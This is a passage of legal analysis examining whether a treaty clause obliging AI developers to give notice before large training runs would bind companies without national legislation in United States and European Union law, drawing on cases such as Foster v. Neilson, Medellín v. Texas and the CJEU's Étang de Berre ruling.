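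Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a computing cap like the one Scher and colleagues propose and asks how the agreement should end. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China sign the agreement. Finke recommends a five-year term, with withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Companies have no duties in this discussion and appear as interested parties that might prepare to expand in the months before the agreement expires.

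A short notice period gives a drafter worried about sudden withdrawals a reason to prefer national law when choosing between the two model clauses, although Finke does not discuss this. If Larkfield's duty came from the treaty alone, it would end when its government's withdrawal took effect. A national statute would stay in force until the legislature repealed it, unless the legislature had tied it to the treaty.

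### The Paris Call

Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in their own names on 9 November 2026, alongside six countries, including France and Canada. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

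The Paris Call is a declaration rather than a treaty, and a company could not have become a party to a treaty by signing one. Its promises are also a poor substitute for a reporting duty, because an incident alert comes after something has gone wrong, while the model clauses require notice before training starts. Still, the Call is some evidence that large developers will accept commitments in their own names when the terms are loose enough.

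| Text | Whom it addresses | Is national law required? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | States, which choose how to regulate companies | Not always: existing law, administrative steps or voluntary measures may be enough | Treaty open for signature; only the EU had ratified by October 2026; not in force |
| MIRI's website draft | States, apart from a few clauses with no clear addressee | Yes for penalties on restricted research; in practice also for training reports | Unofficial draft |
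| Scher and colleagues | States, led by the United States and China | In practice, yes | Unofficial draft |
| Scholefield and colleagues | States, which would make cloud providers report | In practice, yes | Unofficial list of provisions |
| Finke | States | Not specified | Academic proposal with no treaty clauses |
| Paris Call | The states and companies that signed | No | Declaration, not a treaty |

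## Whether the duty takes effect in United States law without a statute

The published drafts of AI treaties leave companies' own duties to national law, but courts in some countries will apply a treaty without a statute. American courts do this for only some treaties. Suppose Larkfield trains its models in California, two-thirds of the Senate has approved the reporting treaty, and the president has ratified it, but Congress has passed no law to carry it out. Larkfield must then send its notice by 1 September only if the clause is self-executing, meaning that American courts apply it as law without a statute. Executive agreements, which skip the Senate vote, raise separate problems.

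### Two readings of one Spanish treaty

Some treaties need legislation before they take effect in United States law, but this exception is not in the text of the Constitution. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, makes treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", along with federal statutes and the Constitution itself, and requires judges in every state to follow them. The exception comes from a dispute over land in Louisiana.

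In *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), the U.S. Supreme Court heard a claim by Foster and Elam to 3,000 arpents (about 2,500 acres) east of the Mississippi. Their title came from a grant a Spanish governor made in January 1804, after the United States had bought Louisiana from France. The American government maintained that the purchase included this strip, and Congress had annulled Spain's later grants there. Foster and Elam relied on the 1819 treaty in which Spain ceded Florida. Article 8 provided that earlier Spanish grants "shall be ratified and confirmed" to the people in possession.

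Chief Justice John Marshall asked whether Article 8 confirmed the grants or only promised that the United States would pass laws to confirm them. A treaty, Marshall wrote, is by nature a contract between nations, but the Constitution makes it law, so an American court must treat it like a statute "whenever it operates of itself". If instead one side promises to perform an act, judges cannot apply the promise until the legislature has carried it out. Article 8 did not declare the grants "hereby confirmed", and Marshall concluded that Congress still had to confirm them. Congress had not done so, and the claim failed.

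Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the same article again in *United States v. Percheman* (1833). Juan Percheman claimed 2,000 acres in East Florida that the Spanish governor had granted him in 1815. This time the judges compared the English text with the equally authentic Spanish text. In translation, the Spanish text provided that the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed", so Congress did not need to act. The English words could also have that meaning, so the Court adopted it and upheld Percheman's claim. The judges believed they would have read the article this way in Foster's case if they had known about the Spanish wording.

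A treaty on training runs would probably have several authentic texts, perhaps including English and Chinese. If the English text required developers to notify the Secretariat and the Chinese text required governments to ensure notification, an American court would have grounds to read the duty as falling either on developers directly or on governments.

### Medellín v. Texas

The Supreme Court did not examine the distinction in any depth again until *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A Texas court had sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified, but they never did. Mexico sued the United States in the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In 2004 the ICJ ruled that Medellín and 50 other Mexicans were entitled to a review of their convictions,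 even if they had raised the violation too late under state rules. Texas refused to give Medellín a review because he had raised it too late.

Everyone agreed that the ICJ's ruling bound the United States internationally, but the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that it was not law in a Texas courtroom. Chief Justice John Roberts began with the words of the treaties. The United States had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over consular disputes in one of them, but that treaty contained nothing about the effect of a judgment. The duty to obey came from Article 94 of the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions. Roberts read this as a promise that governments would act in future through their political branches, not as an instruction to courts, and he pointed out that it did not contain the words "shall" or "must".

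The rest of Article 94 strengthened this reading. If a country ignores a judgment, the winning side can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts reasoned that the president and Senate who accepted the Charter had kept the option of not complying, and that automatic enforcement by American judges would remove it. He also gave weight to the executive branch's view of the treaties and to Medellín's inability to name a country whose courts treated ICJ judgments as binding at home.

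That argument could easily apply to an AI treaty. If other parties must take complaints about unreported runs to a council of states, Larkfield's lawyers can argue that the treaty already provides a diplomatic remedy.

President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to the ICJ's decision, but the Supreme Court held that he lacked the power to do so. A president's authority must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and only Congress can turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law. On the Court's reasoning, a president who tries to do this alone contradicts the understanding on which the Senate approved the treaty. The government also cited the president's long-standing power to settle claims with foreign countries, but the Court confined that power to agreements about civil claims. The president could still use other lawful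 means to comply with the ICJ's decision. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008 without the review.

For the same reasons, a president could not order Larkfield to report its training run solely on the basis of a treaty that is not self-executing. It is also unclear whether Congress must pass legislation to implement such a treaty. When the House of Representatives debated a treaty with Britain in 1796, Alexander Hamilton argued that the House had to provide the money for it, while James Madison, then a member, argued that it could refuse. According to Mulligan, no court has settled the question.

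### Section 310 and the four reasons

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Section 310 of its *Restatement (Fourth)* on foreign relations law, adopted in 2018, covers self-execution. Under it, a court asks whether a provision's text and context are consistent with an understanding by the president and the Senate that judges would apply it directly. The court considers how precise and obligatory the provision is, and whether it should take effect at once or after further steps by the political branches. If the Senate stated its view when it approved the treaty, the court will generally follow that view. If the Constitution requires a statute, the provision is not self-executing, even if the president and the Senate intended it to be.

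*Self-Executing International Agreements and Private Rights of Action* (Schaefer 2024) proposes that courts also consider whether the treaty has its own means of international enforcement and whether other countries give the provision direct effect. Both factors would probably count against the clause addressed to companies, because any treaty body is likely to have some complaints procedure and many parties would need their own statutes to give the clause effect.

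"Not self-executing" can mean several different things. Vázquez (2016), in *Four Problems with the Draft Restatement's Treatment of Treaty Self-Execution*, sorts the reasons for the label into four:

- **Constitutionality.** The treaty tries to do something that only a statute can do, such as making conduct a crime.
- **Justiciability.** The duty is too vague for a judge to apply, or depends on policy choices. A promise to use best efforts is an example.
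- **Intent.** The treaty itself expects legislation to carry it out, as Marshall thought of the English text in Foster's case.
- **Private right of action.** The treaty may be law, but it does not give the person who is suing a right to sue.

A drafter can address the last three by writing precise duties, avoiding promises of future action and naming who may go to court, but no wording can cure a constitutional defect. Lower courts have held that a treaty alone cannot appropriate federal money. One judge wrote in 1925 that treaties promising payments were "ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury" until Congress appropriated the funds. The United States could promise to pay a share of the Secretariat's budget, but Congress would have to vote the money. Courts have also suggested that treaties cannot impose taxes, so a levy on developers to support the Secretariat would be doubtful too.

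Penalties matter more for the reporting duty. Mulligan cites lower-court opinions that treaties cannot create criminal liability by themselves, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on the point. In a 1980 whaling case, a federal appeals court wrote more broadly that treaty rules which "penalize individuals" need legislation to take effect. If that covers civil fines as well as crimes, a fine of $1 million a day added to the company-addressed clause would have no effect in an American court without a statute. The fine might even weaken the clause, because Larkfield could argue that all of it needs a statute. A duty to notify with no fine attached would be easier to defend, because it neither punishes anyone nor spends money.

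### When the treaty is silent

Treaties seldom specify how each country's courts should treat them, because constitutions differ too much for one formula to suit all the parties. In a close case, the result may therefore depend on whether the court presumes that a treaty needs a statute when the text doesn't say.

Vázquez argues for a presumption that treaties are self-executing unless they contemplate legislation. The Supremacy Clause covers all treaties, Marshall's reasoning in Percheman's case supports this presumption, and the Supreme Court has enforced many treaties, often without asking whether they were self-executing. Vázquez also disagrees with the Restatement about whose intention matters, arguing that Marshall was interpreting what the two countries had agreed, so a court should look for the treaty parties' intention. What the president and Senate thought is evidence of that intention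 but does not settle it unless they put their view in a formal declaration.

Ramsey (2015) likewise argues from the constitutional text, under which judges "shall be bound" by treaties. Only something in the treaty itself can release them, not unilateral wishes on the American side. Sloss (2012) considers the search for the treaty makers' intention mistaken, because the intention that courts claim to find is usually a fiction. Sloss would have courts treat self-execution as two questions. The first is what the treaty obliges the United States to do, which is a matter of interpreting the treaty. The second is which American institution has the authority to do it, which is a matter of domestic law, answered by the Constitution and existing statutes.

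There is also a historical argument for the opposite view. Georgetown Law's *Related Citations*, a research guide, summarises two 1999 articles from the same law journal. John Yoo concluded that the framers of the Constitution did not think treaties could exercise legislative power at home without the consent of Congress, while Martin Flaherty argued that the framers meant treaties to take effect on ratification. Yoo's position has some force for a reporting duty, because the House of Representatives votes on every federal statute but not on treaties. A self-executing clause would let the president and two-thirds of the Senate regulate an American company's conduct inside the United States without the House's consent.

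Lawyers who presume that treaties are not self-executing also quote *Medellín*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that a president who wants a treaty to have domestic effect can make sure it contains "language plainly providing for domestic enforceability". He defended the focus on text by arguing that senators need to know what they are voting for. If judges could decide later, case by case, whether a treaty has domestic effect, he argued, the Senate would be writing them "a blank check".

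That language is strong, but it does not amount to a rule that a treaty is self-executing only if it says so. In the same opinion, the Court accepted that some treaties are self-executing and others are not, depending on their terms. Four of the nine justices expressly rejected a presumption against self-execution: the three dissenters and Justice John Paul Stevens, who voted with the majority on the result. The 2015 draft of the Restatement adopted no presumption in either direction, and Vázquez criticised it for that. Vázquez's argument about the constitutional text seems stronger. Even so, a lawyer advising Larkfield would be right to expect a sceptical judge, because lower courts were already moving away from self-execution before *Medellín*.

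The two sides also disagree about the domestic legal status of a treaty provision that is not self-executing. One view is that it is still the law of the land, though no court can enforce it, and another is that it has no domestic legal status. Mulligan describes an intermediate position, in which nobody can sue under the provision but a defendant can rely on it as a defense to prosecution. The disagreement could matter to Larkfield's board. If the duty is law, a manager who ignores it is breaking the law even if no court will enforce it, and some companies would comply for that reason.

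### What the Senate and later Congresses can do

The Senate can usually decide whether a treaty needs a statute to take effect before the question reaches a court. It can attach conditions to its approval, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty. One common condition is a declaration that some or all of the treaty is not self-executing. The Senate attached such a declaration to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and in 2004 the Supreme Court cited it as a reason the covenant created no obligations that federal courts could enforce.

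A declaration can cover some articles of a treaty and not others. When the United States joined the UN convention against corruption, it declared the whole treaty non-self-executing except for two articles on extradition and legal assistance, which had to work with existing American procedures. The Senate could do the same with an AI treaty and leave only the notification clause self-executing.

Scholars dispute whether these declarations are valid. Just Security's *Non-Self-Executing Treaties in the Draft Restatement of Foreign Relations Law* distinguishes five interpretations of them and argues that two of the five are probably unconstitutional. Ramsey's argument would also cast doubt on a declaration that has no basis in the treaty's text. Vázquez accepts the declarations as valid and effective. Anyone planning an AI treaty should assume that courts will follow such declarations, since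 the Supreme Court has done so.

A treaty that forbids reservations would not usually prevent the United States from declaring that the treaty is not self-executing. A reservation changes a country's obligations to the other parties, while this declaration leaves them intact and is meant only to keep American courts from enforcing them without a statute.

Recent practice makes a declaration likely. Since *Medellín*, the executive branch and the Senate's foreign relations committee have taken care to specify, before a treaty is approved, whether it needs a new statute. Most recent treaties with many parties have not been self-executing and have relied on existing or new legislation. When new legislation is necessary, the president normally delays ratification until Congress has passed it, so that the country is not in breach when the treaty takes effect. If the government follows that practice,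 Larkfield will not have a treaty duty without a statute to implement it.

Congress could also easily undo a self-executing clause. Self-executing treaties rank equally with federal statutes, and under the last-in-time rule, courts apply whichever came later when the two conflict. A new clause could therefore override an older federal statute, as well as any conflicting state law. But if the treaty took effect in 2028 and Congress passed a law in 2030 that freed American developers from sending notices to any foreign or international body, courts would apply the 2030 law and Larkfield's duty would end. The United States would still owe the other parties what it had promised them. A treaty provision that is not self-executing cannot override even an older statute.

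### Why airline and sales treaties are different

American courts apply some treaties to private companies without a general implementing statute, including the Warsaw Convention on airline liability and its successor, the Montreal Convention. In *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* (1999), a passenger sued the airline under New York law over an intrusive security search at John F. Kennedy airport. The Warsaw Convention required bodily injury for compensation, and she had none. The Supreme Court held that the convention's rules were exclusive, so she could not recover under state law either.

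The UN convention on international sales of goods has applied in the United States since 1988. It governs many contracts between businesses in different member countries, unless they opt out, and overrides conflicting state commercial law. If an American manufacturer sues a French supplier over faulty machines, an American judge may decide the case under the convention.

These examples show that a treaty can be self-executing even when the defendant is private and there is no statute. The Supreme Court recognised this in the *Head Money Cases* of 1884, where it described a treaty as mainly a bargain between governments, but one that may also contain rights "capable of enforcement as between private parties" (quoted in Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land*).

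A duty to report to a treaty body is different because breaching it, like breaching the airlines' duty to insure, leaves nobody with a loss to sue over. *International Law at a Crossroads* finds that the treaties the Supreme Court enforced up to the early twentieth century protected four kinds of private right that courts had already long enforced: contracts, property and inheritance, freedom from unlawful detention, and carrying on a trade. The clause addressed to companies protects none of these.

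Because of this difference, the airline and sales cases are weak precedents for a reporting duty, and a court that accepted the clause as law would still have to find someone entitled to enforce it. The clause may nonetheless be self-executing, since the Supremacy Clause is not limited to private rights.

### Who could take Larkfield to court

The Secretariat is the obvious plaintiff, but courts generally presume that treaties do not give anyone a private right to sue. The oil-pollution fund can go to court in its member states because its treaty requires them to recognise it as a legal person. A similar article would help the Secretariat appear in an American court, but the Secretariat would still have to show that the treaty gave it a claim against the company. A rival developer or a campaign group would have to show the same, and also that the missing notice had harmed it.

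The federal government has a better chance of enforcing the duty without a statute. In *Sanitary District v. United States* (1925), it sued the public corporation that ran Chicago's sewers. The corporation had permission to take 250,000 cubic feet of water a minute from Lake Michigan, and the government accused it of taking between 400,000 and 600,000. This lowered the Great Lakes, and a 1909 treaty with Britain restricted changes to their level. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the United States could sue partly "to carry out treaty obligations to a foreign power". The Attorney General could bring the case by virtue of the office, without a statute authorising it.

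By this reasoning, the Attorney General could ask a federal court to order Larkfield to send its notice, or to delay its run until 30 days after sending one. If the company disobeyed, the court could punish it for contempt. The clause has no penalty of its own, and this one would apply only to disobeying the court, not to the earlier failure to send notice.

The precedent is weaker than this suggests. Holmes called the protection of interstate and foreign commerce "the main ground" of the suit, and an 1899 statute also prohibited what Chicago was doing. The defendant was a state agency asserting powers under state law, not a private company. Larkfield's case would involve no such statute or state law. Schaefer finds conflicting signals even on whether the United States has an inherent right to sue to invalidate state laws that breach international agreements.

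The Chicago litigation was also slow. The government sued in October 1913, the trial judge kept the case for about six years before giving an oral opinion, and the Supreme Court decided it in January 1925. Larkfield's run would last about 70 days, so the Attorney General would need an emergency order. The Attorney General would first have to find out that a run was coming, which is the information the notice was meant to provide.

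### The two clauses under the test

Judges have classified several treaty phrases that resemble the model clauses. In *Medellín*, Justice Stevens compared the UN Charter's wording with that of two treaties at opposite ends of the range. In 2021, a federal appeals court classified treaty language in a decision on enforcing arbitration agreements.

| Treaty wording | Where it comes from | How American judges read it |
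|---|---|---|
| Governments "undertake to adopt the legislative, technical and administrative measures" | Plant protection convention of 1951 | Clearly not self-executing |
| Grants "shall be ratified and confirmed" | 1819 treaty with Spain, English text read alone | Promise that Congress will act |
| Each member "undertakes to comply" | UN Charter, Article 94 | Promise of future political action |
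| Grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed" | 1819 treaty with Spain, Spanish text in translation | Law at once |
| Courts "shall" enforce arbitration agreements | UN convention on arbitration | Law at once |
| Decisions "shall be enforceable in the territories of the States Parties" | Law of the sea convention, on its seabed chamber; the United States has not joined | Incorporates the decisions into domestic law |

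**The state-addressed clause** provides that each party "shall require every developer under its jurisdiction to notify the Secretariat". If the Senate attached no declaration, the Constitution would not obviously require a statute, because the clause creates no crime and spends no money. The clause is also fairly precise. But the verb "require" describes something the government still has to do. In Foster v. Neilson, Marshall had to ask who would confirm the Spanish grants, whereas this clause names the party that must act. The word "shall" does not show that the clause takes effect without a statute, since the English text in Foster contained it too.

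This clause is almost certainly not self-executing. Vázquez presumes that treaties are self-executing, but not when a treaty provides for legislation. Ramsey looks for a reason in the text to treat a treaty as non-self-executing, and there is one here. Without a statute, Larkfield could start its run on 1 October and tell nobody, and the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

The company-addressed clause provides that "a developer shall notify the Secretariat" and does not call for further action by Congress. It specifies who must act, when, and above what size of training run. A court might have to decide whether a model trained in four stages counts as one run or four, but judges regularly settle similar questions about statutes. On the text alone, this clause is much closer to the Spanish version of Article 8 than to "undertakes to comply".

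The clause is weak because it does not mention national courts. A judge who shared Vázquez's view would probably apply it anyway, but one who wanted plain language about domestic enforcement would find none, and might add that the treaty leaves complaints to diplomacy. If the Senate stayed silent, the clause could therefore be self-executing, but the outcome is too uncertain to rely on. A Senate declaration that the clause is not self-executing would almost certainly settle the question. If the Senate instead declared it self-executing, Larkfield would have a legal duty on 1 September that the Attorney General might be able to enforce by injunction, though there would still be no fine for missing the deadline.

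One natural improvement would make things worse in an American court. To settle whether the clause binds companies in international law, a drafter might add that it binds developers directly and that "each Party shall also give effect to it in national law". Larkfield's lawyers would quote the second half of that addition as a promise of legislation, just like the one Marshall found in the treaty with Spain. A drafter who wants direct effect in the United States needs something closer to the law of the sea convention:

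> This Article has the force of law in the territory of each Party from the day the treaty enters into force for that Party, except where its constitution requires legislation.

The exception lets dualist countries join without first passing a statute. In the United States, the sentence would give judges the plain language that the Supreme Court called for in *Medellín*. A Senate declaration that the article was not self-executing would contradict the treaty itself and arguably amount to a reservation. If the treaty forbade reservations, senators who objected to direct effect might have to reject the whole treaty.

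## Whether the duty has direct effect in European Union law

Suppose Larkfield trains its models in France, and the European Union has joined the reporting treaty but has passed no law to carry it out. The company must then send its notice by 1 September only if the clause has direct effect, the EU's counterpart to self-execution. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has final authority on this question, has given direct effect to many treaty provisions but has refused it to some of the treaties that an AI agreement would most resemble.

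### How a treaty becomes part of EU law

Under Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states. The article does not mention courts or companies. In *Haegeman* (1974), a dispute over charges on Greek wine, the CJEU filled part of this gap by holding that such an agreement is an "integral part" of EU law once it is in force, so it does not have to be copied into a statute first. In 1997 the European Parliament complained that this left EU law too open to international law, and asked for a rule that agreements apply only after an EU legal act has adopted them. Ghazaryan (2018) notes in *Who Are the 'Gatekeepers'?* that nothing came of the request.

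An agreement ranks below the EU's founding treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights but above ordinary EU legislation. It therefore has a stronger position than a treaty in the United States, where Congress can override a self-executing treaty with a later statute. If the clause addressed to companies had direct effect in the EU, a later EU regulation could not release Larkfield from it.

A treaty can have direct effect in EU law only if it binds the EU itself. In *Intertanko* (2008), tanker owners challenged an EU directive by relying on MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships. Every member state was a party to MARPOL, but the EU was not, and it had not taken over all of its members' powers in that field. The CJEU therefore refused to test the directive against the convention. If all 27 member states joined an AI treaty without the EU, each country's constitution would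 determine the treaty's effect there.

The EU would probably want to join a reporting treaty. It approved the Council of Europe's AI convention through *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The Council of the European Union, in which national ministers vote, reasoned that only the EU should become a party because the convention largely overlaps with the AI Act. It left open how powers would be divided between the EU and its member states for future AI agreements. National security remains each member state's responsibility, so a reporting treaty that governments presented as a security measure might need both the EU and its members as parties.

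### The two-part test

If the parties to a treaty have specified its effect in their domestic courts, the CJEU follows what they agreed. The Court decides the question itself only if they have not. This rule comes from *Hauptzollamt Mainz v. C A Kupferberg & Cie. KG*, decided in 1982. The EEC's free trade agreement with Portugal did not specify its effect in domestic courts, and the Court held that a German wine importer could rely on the agreement's ban on discriminatory taxes.

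When a treaty does not say whether it has direct effect, the Court considers whether the agreement's nature and purpose allow private persons to rely on it, and whether the provision is clear, precise and unconditional. In the usual wording, from *Demirel* (1987), the provision must contain "a clear and precise obligation" that does not depend on "the adoption of any subsequent measures". Meryem Demirel, the wife of a Turkish worker in Germany, lost because the EEC's agreement with Turkey left the free movement of workers to later decisions by a joint council.

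The condition about later measures matters most for drafters. If an AI treaty left the Secretariat to define "training run", the duty could have no direct effect until the Secretariat had done so. The definition could then itself have direct effect, because in *Sevince* (1990) the CJEU held that decisions of the same EEC–Turkey council could apply directly. Non-binding guidance is less of a problem. The EU's partnership agreement with Russia provided for recommendations on how to carry out its ban on discrimination, but in *Simutenkov* (2005) the Court held that these would only "facilitate" compliance with a rule that already applied.

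The judges do not always consider the two parts in the same order. Ghazaryan observes that they have often started with the provision's wording in cases on bilateral agreements, and with the nature of the whole treaty in cases where they went on to deny direct effect. The order may affect the result, because a precise clause in a treaty with a strong diplomatic character has a better chance of direct effect if the Court reads the clause first.

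### Treaties that failed and treaties that passed

The CJEU first refused to give a trade agreement direct effect in *International Fruit Company* (1972), where Dutch importers argued that limits on apple imports broke the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The Court found the GATT too flexible to apply, since governments could negotiate exceptions and settle disputes by consultation. The World Trade Organization (WTO) brought in firmer rules in 1995, but the Court still refused in *Portugal v Council* (1999). One reason was that some of the EU's main trading partners did not let their own courts apply WTO rules, so direct effect would have restricted the EU's negotiators but not their counterparts.

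Larkfield's lawyers could argue against direct effect on grounds of reciprocity. The United States would probably declare an AI treaty non-self-executing, so European developers would have an enforceable duty under the treaty alone and their American rivals would not. But the CJEU has generally given reciprocity no weight outside WTO law.

The tanker owners in *Intertanko* also relied on the UN law of the sea convention, which does bind the EU. The Court again ruled against them, holding that the convention gives rights to ships through the states whose flags they fly and does not contain rules meant "to apply directly and immediately to individuals". It is easier to argue that a clause beginning "A developer shall notify" applies directly to developers.

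In 2011 the CJEU let American airlines rely on the Open Skies agreement between the EU and the United States, but not on the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, when they challenged the EU's decision to include flights in its emissions trading scheme. The airlines could rely on the Open Skies agreement because it contained rules "designed to apply directly and immediately to airlines". The Kyoto Protocol gave its parties flexibility over how and how fast to meet their commitments, and left cases of non-compliance to a conference of the parties. Its article on aviation only required states to pursue emission limits through the UN's aviation agency. An AI treaty with a fixed threshold and deadline would give governments less flexibility, but it would very likely have a similar procedure for non-compliance.

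In *IATA and ELFAA* (2006), airlines used the Montreal Convention on airline liability to challenge an EU regulation on compensation for passengers whose flights were cancelled or delayed. The CJEU found in a single paragraph that three of the convention's articles were unconditional and precise enough to test the regulation against, but it upheld the regulation.

Two less famous cases in which the CJEU refused direct effect are more useful for drafting a treaty. *SCF* (2012) concerned royalties for music played in an Italian dental practice. The treaty on performers' rights obliged its parties "to adopt, in accordance with their legal systems, the measures necessary" to apply it, and the CJEU held that individuals could not rely on this wording. In the *Brown Bear* case (2011), a Slovak environmental group could not rely on the Aarhus Convention's article on public access to environmental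 justice, because the article protected only people who met criteria in national law.

Gallo and Labus (2025) argue in *The direct effect (or lack thereof) of international law* that many refusals of direct effect have political reasons that the legal test doesn't capture. They find the CJEU more willing to apply a treaty against a national measure than against EU legislation. If they are right, the company-addressed clause has one advantage, because the Court could apply it to Larkfield without striking down any EU law. But the judges might hesitate to enforce a security agreement that the EU's political institutions wanted to manage themselves.

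### The fishermen and the power station

The closest case to a reporting duty is the CJEU's *Case C-213/03 Syndicat professionnel coordination des pêcheurs de l'étang de Berre* (2004). Électricité de France (EDF) ran a hydroelectric station that released fresh water from the river Durance into the Étang de Berre, a saltwater lagoon near Marseille, and local fishermen complained of damage to the aquatic environment. A protocol on Mediterranean pollution that bound the EU made certain discharges "strictly subject" to authorisation by national authorities, but EDF had no authorisation. The fishermen's union asked a court in Marseille to shut the station down and to impose a periodic penalty if EDF disobeyed.

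Chuah (2004) reports in *Direct effect of the Barcelona Convention* that the Marseille court doubted that the protocol had direct effect and did not want to end three decades of electricity generation in an urgent hearing. The appeal court held that EDF could not usefully apply for an authorisation because France had never set the technical criteria for granting one. Larkfield could make the same argument if the treaty entered into force before the Secretariat could receive notices.

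France's highest civil court then referred the question to the CJEU. EDF argued that the protocol was too vague, since authorities only had to take "due account" of a list of factors, and that its parties still had to agree common standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, replied that the missing standards only gave member states more discretion and should not stop the protocol from operating. The CJEU held that the rule was clear, precise and unconditional, even though national authorities had discretion over individual permits, and that "any interested party" could rely on it in a national court. It added that the rule prohibited unauthorised discharges of even non-toxic substances if they reduced the oxygen in the water.

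The judgment supports both model clauses. The CJEU described the obligation as requiring member states to make discharges subject to authorisation, but its effect was to prohibit a company's unauthorised discharges. In EU law, a treaty may therefore restrict companies without naming them. Prior authorisation is also a heavier burden than prior notice, so a court that could enforce an authorisation requirement should have little difficulty enforcing a notice requirement.

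It is harder to say how far the judgment applies to a private company. EDF belonged to the French state until November 2004, four months after the ruling. In other areas of EU law, the CJEU treats some state-controlled companies that provide public services as part of the state, and Gáspár-Szilágyi concludes that the EDF case was not a true dispute between private parties. The judgment did not rely on EDF's ownership, so the union might also have won against a private electricity company, but the case does not establish this.

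The fishermen also depended on the lagoon for their livelihood. The CJEU left French courts to decide who had enough interest to sue, and the fishermen were obvious candidates. Who would qualify if a company failed to file a notice about a training run is much less clear. Although the fishermen won, the CJEU did not order the station to close. EDF pointed out in a statement to Agence Europe (2004) that the ruling had not decided whether its discharges were lawful, and that the French courts would do so. Chuah calls direct effect "a blunt instrument" because it could make the discharges unlawful without setting out how EDF could obtain a permit.

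Three months later, the CJEU held that France had itself broken the protocol, partly because it had not changed its authorisation rules after the protocol was concluded. As Gallo and Labus explain, the Court does not ask about direct effect when the Commission sues a member state. This makes the clause addressed to states stronger in the EU than in most places. If the EU had joined the treaty and France did not do its part, the Commission could sue France, and the CJEU could fine France if it ignored the judgment.

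### Claims against private companies

Gáspár-Szilágyi found in 2015 that the CJEU had never expressly confirmed that an international agreement can have direct effect against a private party (horizontal direct effect). Gallo and Labus reached the same conclusion ten years later.

The CJEU has come closest in two cases about sport. Maroš Kolpak, a Slovak handball player in Germany, challenged the German Handball Federation's limit on players from outside the EU. Slovakia had not yet joined the EU, but its association agreement banned discrimination against Slovak workers. In 2003 the Court held that Kolpak could rely on the ban, even though the federation was a private body. Igor Simutenkov, a Russian footballer in Spain, won a similar case against the Spanish football federation in 2005 under the EU's partnership agreement with Russia.

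Gallo and Labus have no doubt that the Court applied the agreements to relations between private parties in these cases. Gáspár-Szilágyi calls the effect "quasi-vertical", because a sports federation regulates a whole profession much as a public authority would. Gáspár-Szilágyi's reading is safer for anyone drafting a reporting duty, because Larkfield does not regulate anybody and its lawyers could easily distinguish both cases.

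Disputes between ordinary companies provide less guidance. In *Polydor* (1982), two record companies disagreed about imports of a Bee Gees album from Portugal, which was not yet a member state. The English court asked whether private parties could enforce the EEC–Portugal agreement directly, but the CJEU interpreted the agreement without answering that question. It had also avoided the issue in a 1977 dispute between two traders over mislabelled Spanish grapes.

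EU directives are a less encouraging comparison. Much like the state-addressed clause, a directive instructs member states to achieve a result through their own laws. The CJEU held in *Marshall* (1986) that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on an individual. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), an Italian consumer wanted to cancel a language course she had bought from a private company. A directive gave consumers that right, but Italy had not enacted it, so she could not rely on the directive against the company.

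The CJEU has been just as strict when authorities rely on a directive. Dutch prosecutors charged a café business, Kolpinghuis Nijmegen, with selling carbonated tap water as mineral water and cited a directive that the Netherlands had not yet put into national law. The Court ruled in 1987 that a directive cannot create or increase criminal liability without national legislation.

Gáspár-Szilágyi warns against applying the rule on directives to treaties. That rule rests on Article 288 TFEU, which distinguishes directives from regulations that apply directly, whereas Article 216(2) draws no such distinction between agreements. This is a fairly good reason not to extend *Marshall* to treaties, but *Kolpinghuis* rested on the principle that people must be able to know in advance what the law will punish them for, which also applies to an unimplemented treaty. Since a public authority is the most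 likely body to pursue Larkfield over a missing notice, a fine based only on the treaty would be very vulnerable to challenge.

### How the EU rules out direct effect in advance

EU negotiators now often settle in the agreement itself whether it has direct effect, before a court has to. The agreement with Canada and Russia on humane animal trapping, published in 1998, stated that it was "not self-executing", a term from American law. Such provisions were rare until the 2010s. Since then, trade agreements with Canada, Japan, Singapore, Vietnam, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, among others, have wholly or largely excluded direct effect. Under the *Kupferberg* rule, the CJEU must respect these clauses.

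The usual final provisions of EU trade agreements would be dangerous in a reporting treaty because they would contradict its clause addressed to companies. The agreement with Canada, for example, provides that nothing in it shall be read as "conferring rights or imposing obligations on persons", apart from those created between the parties under international law. Parties rarely agree on the opposite, but a 2006 agreement that created a common aviation area with several of the EU's neighbours requires each party to ensure that people can invoke their rights under it in national courts.

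The law is less certain when only the EU has indicated whether a treaty should have direct effect. Article 3 of the decision approving the AI convention requires the EU to implement it "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The decision does not mention direct effect, but this wording suggests that the Council of the European Union did not expect courts to apply the convention by itself. The Council was more explicit when it approved the association agreement with Georgia in 2016. It decided that nobody could directly invoke any part of the agreement in EU or national courts, even though the text agreed with Georgia excluded direct effect only for certain parts.

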